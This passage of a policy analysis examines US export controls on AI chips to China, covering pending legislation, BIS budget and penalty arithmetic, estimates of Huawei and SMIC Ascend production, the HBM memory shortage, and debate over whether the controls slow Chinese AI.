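The bill is also looser than the phrase "location verification" suggests. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, which could mean signals from the chip, inspections, or statements from the companies themselves. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't say that they must be random or come at short notice. An owner who knows the date can prepare. This concern seems right,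 since the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly knew how to pass roughly this kind of test, a scheduled check of serial numbers. If Commerce chose scheduled inspections, the law could catch little smuggling even when fully in effect.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put three export control bills into the annual defense bill: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act, and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment. China protested, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3, giving the sponsors the last approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills look likely to pass. However, Nvidia successfully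 lobbied in 2025 to keep an earlier chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, out of that year's defense bill.

The whistleblower bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, has had less success. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2025. The Senate passed it on May 20, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate passes Rounds’ bill to crack down on smuggling of U.S. chips*. *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from Rounds' office, describes the vote as unanimous. In June the bill was pending in the House, and it isn't one of the three bills that Scott approved for the defense package.

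The bill would give people who volunteer original information between 10% and 30% of the penalties BIS collects as a result, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). IAPS's *Issue Brief* on the bill predicts that the program will pay for itself. It cites the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which has helped bring in over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. The comparison is useful but too favorable, because the commission mostly deals with companies and people whose money American courts can reach. An employee who reports a shell company in Kuala Lumpur may get no reward because BIS can't collect the penalty, so the rewards would probably work best on staff at large chip and server companies.

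### How much money does BIS need?

Most of these measures would give BIS more to read, inspect or approve, and Grunewald has argued since 2023 that the agency is too small for the work it already has. In their report that year, Grunewald and Aird suggested giving it about $50 million more, an increase of roughly a quarter.

Grunewald made the case at more length in *Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers* (April 2024), a post written with Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. Licence applications had doubled in ten years to 40,000 a year. BIS had only recently hired its second Mandarin speaker, and at one point only one employee could run the system for publishing its rules. Grunewald and Hammond write that its agents enforced the controls with Google searches and giant spreadsheets. They supported the agency's request for $223 million for fiscal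 2025, up from $191 million, and mentioned charging a fee for some licence applications so that the budget would grow with demand. But they thought BIS most needed better technology, such as machine learning to screen applications and find odd patterns in supply chains.

According to the post, funding for the agency's core activities had been "essentially flat" after inflation for over a decade. Others have claimed that enforcement funding fell in real terms. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that total BIS funding roughly doubled from 2013 to 2024. US consumer prices rose by about 35% over those years, so if GAO's figures aren't adjusted for inflation, total funding still grew by nearly half in real terms.

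These claims can all be true if most of the growth went to something other than traditional export control work. BIS did take on new duties, such as reviewing foreign technology in American networks and vehicles. Even so, "flat for a decade" describes at most part of the budget, and readers could easily think it means all of it. The increased workload is a better argument for more funding, since in 2013 there were no broad controls on AI chips to enforce and no sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine.

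### Would the increase pay for itself?

For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration requested $313 million for BIS, $122 million more than the agency's existing $191 million. Grunewald supported the request. Accounts of it give slightly different totals, but $313 million matches the stated increase.

Part of the case for the $122 million increase is that penalties on about 2,100 smuggled H100s would cover it. That is only 1.5% of the 140,000 chips that Grunewald thinks smugglers moved in 2024. But the penalties would have to average about $58,000 a chip, roughly twice what an H100 costs. For a large order, the most BIS can normally impose as a civil penalty for a violation is twice the value of the transaction, so it would have to impose close to the maximum every time.

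BIS would also have to collect the money. It can do this with a large company such as Seagate, which agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million over about five years for selling hard drives to Huawei. That is more than twice the proposed budget increase. But a shell company that has already sent its servers to China has little left to collect. Every year that the higher budget lasts, the penalties would also have to be in addition to what BIS would have collected on its old budget. If whistleblowers received 30% of the money, BIS would need to penalize about 3,000 chips' worth of smuggling instead of 2,100.

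One or two settlements the size of Seagate's could still cover the cost, but settlements that large come from large companies, and much of the smuggling that Grunewald describes involves small ones. I'd put less weight on this argument than on the simpler one that $122 million is cheap if it keeps even a few thousand chips from Chinese military buyers.

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, $44 million more than before. The increase was close to what Grunewald and Aird had suggested in 2023 but only 36% of the one the administration wanted. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $450 million, nearly double the 2026 level. If Congress again granted 36% of the requested increase, BIS would get about $312 million, almost exactly what the administration requested for fiscal 2026.

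### What money can't fix

A larger budget wouldn't have prevented some of BIS's recent failures. For a long time, it was unclear whether Chinese-owned buyers abroad needed a licence. BIS settled the question with a guidance document, which it could have published at any time with its existing staff. Hiring more agents doesn't help much with enforcing a rule when BIS hasn't decided whether the rule applies.

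The reluctance to penalize is harder to assess. It may come partly from a lack of staff, since proving what a company knew takes investigators, translators and lawyers, and an agency short of all three will tend to pursue only the clearest cases. More money would help with that. But if BIS's leaders want proof of positive knowledge before they fine anyone, even though the written standard is lower, new agents will bring them more cases of the kind they already decline. Congress could test these explanations by asking BIS how many cases its investigators recommended for civil penalties and how many of those it dropped.

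The objection most weakens the claim that the increase pays for itself, because an agency that rarely imposes penalties can't fund itself with them. It is less of a problem for the case for inspectors and licence reviewers, who can stop a shipment without proving that anyone broke the law. Both the new licence requirements in Southeast Asia and a system of authorised importers would need many more of these staff.

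## How many AI chips can Huawei and SMIC make?

How much smuggled chips matter depends on what Chinese companies could buy instead. The main domestic alternative is the Ascend series, which Huawei designs and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, increasingly manufactures. On paper, one Nvidia B200 has the computing power of about five of the newest Ascends. Smuggling would hardly matter if Huawei could make tens of millions of Ascends a year, but it makes far fewer.

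### What China couldn't make in 2023

*Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) explains how a company makes an AI chip. Engineers first design the circuit and use specialized software to turn it into a physical layout. Three Western companies, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA, held more than 80% of the Chinese market for this software, though Chinese firms could sometimes pirate it.

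A factory then prints the layout onto a silicon wafer. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material, projects the pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, and etches away what the pattern leaves exposed. It repeats this for each layer, over hundreds of steps. Another plant cuts the wafer into dies, tests them, and packages the working ones. For an AI chip, packaging means mounting the dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

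China's biggest problem was the machines that project the pattern. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and export restrictions have kept them out of China since 2019. SMIC used older imported machines and reached volume production of 7-nanometer-class chips in 2023, five years after TSMC. Grunewald and Phenicie mention in a footnote that these machines are hard to smuggle because they are huge, few in number, and need a lot of support to install and service.

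The primer came with 18 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, most with deadlines in 2027 or later. Grunewald and Phenicie published no forecasts of their own, so the outcomes don't test Grunewald's judgment. One question was whether the Chinese chip designers Biren or Moore Threads would go public before 2028, and Moore Threads did so in Shanghai in December 2025. Another was what share of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue would come from China, and the answer was about 13%.

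A third question, whether a Chinese factory would fit more than 150 million transistors on a square millimeter by 2027, has no clear answer yet. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process at 113 million in its 2026 report on Huawei, which would make the answer no so far, but Huawei lists 155 million for its 2025 phone chip in its own roadmap. None of the 18 questions was about HBM, which turned out to be the tightest limit on Huawei's production.

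### How the 2025 paper put smuggling in proportion

Grunewald and Fist compared the chips smuggled into China in 2024 with the country's other new supplies that year. These were about a million H20s that Nvidia sold legally, plus Huawei Ascends with dies from SMIC or TSMC.

They based the SMIC part on the number of wafers SMIC could process, its yield, and the share of its capacity that went to AI chips. Their endnote links to a computer notebook instead of listing the inputs, but other published figures can illustrate this kind of estimate. A wafer fits about 80 dies of the size used in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips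 Despite US Sanctions* puts the yield at about 20%.

If SMIC used a tenth of its capacity for Ascends, it would get 72,000 working dies a month. A 910C needs two dies, and about a quarter of the chips fail in packaging, so Huawei would get 27,000 chips a month, or about 320,000 a year. Doubling either the yield or the share of capacity doubles the result, and outsiders don't know either number well.

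The TSMC part is simpler because the dies already exist. TSMC made 2 to 3 million of them for Huawei, in violation of export controls. That is enough for 1 to 1.5 million 910Cs, of which 75% would survive packaging, leaving 750,000 to 1.125 million.

Grunewald and Fist concluded that smuggled chips made up about 10% (range 1% to 40%) of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 and 6% (1% to 30%) of the capacity it acquired for inference, which means running a finished model. They assumed that an H20 achieves 80% of its theoretical speed in inference and 60% in training, while an H100 achieves 12% in inference and 40% in training. On these assumptions, an H20 is worth as much as an H100 for inference but less than a quarter as much for training. Legal H20 imports therefore added relatively more to China's inference capacity, which made the smuggled share of that capacity smaller.

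The TSMC dies matter even more. If one takes the middle of the TSMC range, counts a 910C as 0.8 of an H100, and adds the million H20s, smuggled chips already come to about 10% of training capacity and 6% of inference capacity. SMIC's own production barely affects the result. Grunewald and Fist also seem to have counted all the TSMC dies as supply for 2024, although Huawei hadn't yet turned most of them into chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends that year, mostly 910Bs, which have one die rather than the 910C's two. If the comparison includes only those Ascends, the smuggled share of training capacity roughly doubles, to just under 20%.

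Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total computing power at the end of 2025. This differs from Grunewald and Fist's estimate partly because it includes 2025, which Epoch estimates was a much bigger year for smuggling, and partly because Epoch compares chips by theoretical speed, which makes the H20 look much weaker. Epoch values all of China's H20 imports before the April 2025 ban at the equivalent of around 220,000 H100s, while on Grunewald and Fist's inference measure a million H20s equal a million H100s.

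### How many chips does Huawei make now?

Estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Estimate | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 or fewer | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM |
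| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The lowest figure, 200,000, comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, as reported in The National's *China's AI chip production and development continues at rapid pace* (2025). Patel and colleagues call it "significantly off the mark", but they and Kessler may partly be counting different things. Kessler was talking about Huawei's production capacity, which might leave out chips built from TSMC's dies. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory. So 200,000 could be roughly right for the number of chips China can make by itself, but far too low for the number Huawei shipped.

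In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire describes 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published almost exactly that number three months earlier. The higher figure now looks more likely, although Epoch's agreement with SemiAnalysis is weaker evidence than a fully independent estimate would be, because Epoch uses some of SemiAnalysis's data.

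Patel and colleagues' estimate of 805,000 chips equates to the computing power of roughly 580,000 H100s. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling in the same year is the equivalent of 480,000 H100s. If both are about right, smugglers added nearly as much computing power to China in 2025 as Huawei did. The smuggling estimate has a very wide range, but even its low end would be about a third of Huawei's contribution.

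For 2026, Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, equal to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. According to McGuire, even if Huawei multiplied its 2027 chip production by a hundred, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has less raw computing power than the 910C. Its two dies are about 400 square millimeters each, down from about 665. Epoch thinks Huawei probably shrank them to improve the yield, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If the defect rate were such that 70% of small phone chips worked, about 12% of dies near the maximum size would work.

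### The memory shortage

By late 2025 SMIC could make more Ascend dies than Huawei could use, according to Patel and colleagues, because Huawei did not have enough HBM. BIS had announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, but gave companies until the end of the month to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month. Patel and colleagues put China's total stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks per chip. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

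After that, much depends on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. In *High-Bandwidth Memory*, an AI Frontiers article, Grunewald and Akula (2026) guess that Chinese companies will make about 7 million units of HBM in 2026, enough for 600,000 AI chips. They call the units dies, but the figures are consistent only if they mean finished stacks. At eight stacks per chip and a packaging yield of 70%, 7 million stacks would be enough for about 610,000 chips.

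This estimate is probably too high. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch's estimate for Huawei is 240,000 chips, which need only four stacks each. Zakaria's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* reports that some experts doubted CXMT's yield on its newest HBM would pass 40% before the second half of 2026. Grunewald and Akula do say their numbers are "highly uncertain".

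Huawei has partly worked around the shortage with chips that use slower, more ordinary memory. These make up half of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch expects in 2026. They are better suited to processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of computation, than to generating the answer, which requires repeatedly reading the model from memory. Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 without more smuggled HBM. They seem to have been wrong about the total but closer on chips with HBM, since Epoch expects about 750,000 of those, slightly fewer than Huawei's entire output in 2025.

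Grunewald and Akula argue that the US made the shortage less severe than it could have been. BIS gave a month's notice of its HBM restrictions, which covered loose stacks but not stacks already attached to a processor. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung memory loosely to very simple chips so that buyers in China could remove it. BIS also left CXMT off the Entity List after lobbying from Japan, where the equipment maker Tokyo Electron got 45% of its revenue from China.

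Grunewald and Akula want BIS to add CXMT to the list and to give less warning of new rules. They also want the US to press the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing its machines in China. That would be hard to get because an ally would have to give up revenue. Giving less warning also leaves less time to win allies over, but they accept that trade-off for the sake of speed.

Smuggled memory could matter a lot to China without threatening Nvidia's lead. Epoch considers a deliberately implausible case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. Huawei's output would then be about eleven times what it could make with Chinese memory alone, but still only 11% of Nvidia's.

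### Do the controls work?

*The Substrate* argues in its 2026 article on smuggling that export controls work despite the smuggling. It cites a US government test that put Chinese models about eight months behind American ones. This is weak evidence on its own, because nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls.

DeepSeek's experience is more direct evidence that the chip bans hurt. As Grunewald and Fist point out, its founder said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money, but the bans. DeepSeek later tried to train its R2 model on Ascends. According to Epoch, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

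Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) uses DeepSeek to argue the opposite, that controls alone "will largely fail" to slow Chinese AI because developers adapt. DeepSeek built competitive models cheaply by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. Chatham House adds that countries also compete on how quickly people adopt AI, which often doesn't require the largest models. It proposes combining chip controls with limits on who can use powerful models and rent cloud computing power.

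Grunewald and Fist had answered part of this a year earlier. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on legally bought H800s, so they are weak evidence of how it would have done under the current rules. Grunewald and Fist also think DeepSeek would have built better models with better chips. And American companies can copy an efficient training method, especially one that DeepSeek publishes, and use it on far more hardware. Adaptation would close the gap only if extra computing power stopped helping much, or if Chinese developers kept finding methods that American ones didn't.

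McGuire, who thinks Huawei's weak output proves that the controls work, mostly measures chips, while Chatham House mostly discusses models. The controls could hold back Chinese chip production a great deal and Chinese AI only somewhat. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* takes roughly this middle position: controls can "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them".

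*The Substrate* also argues that there is a strong case for prioritizing controls on chipmaking over controls on chips. The production figures support this. A smuggled server adds eight chips, while a lithography machine can help make thousands a month for years and is much harder to hide. But equipment controls take effect slowly. According to one analysis that Grunewald and Akula cite, CXMT has already stockpiled enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. Stricter equipment controls would therefore do little to reduce China's supply of computing power in the next year or so, when smuggled chips may still be providing a large part of it.
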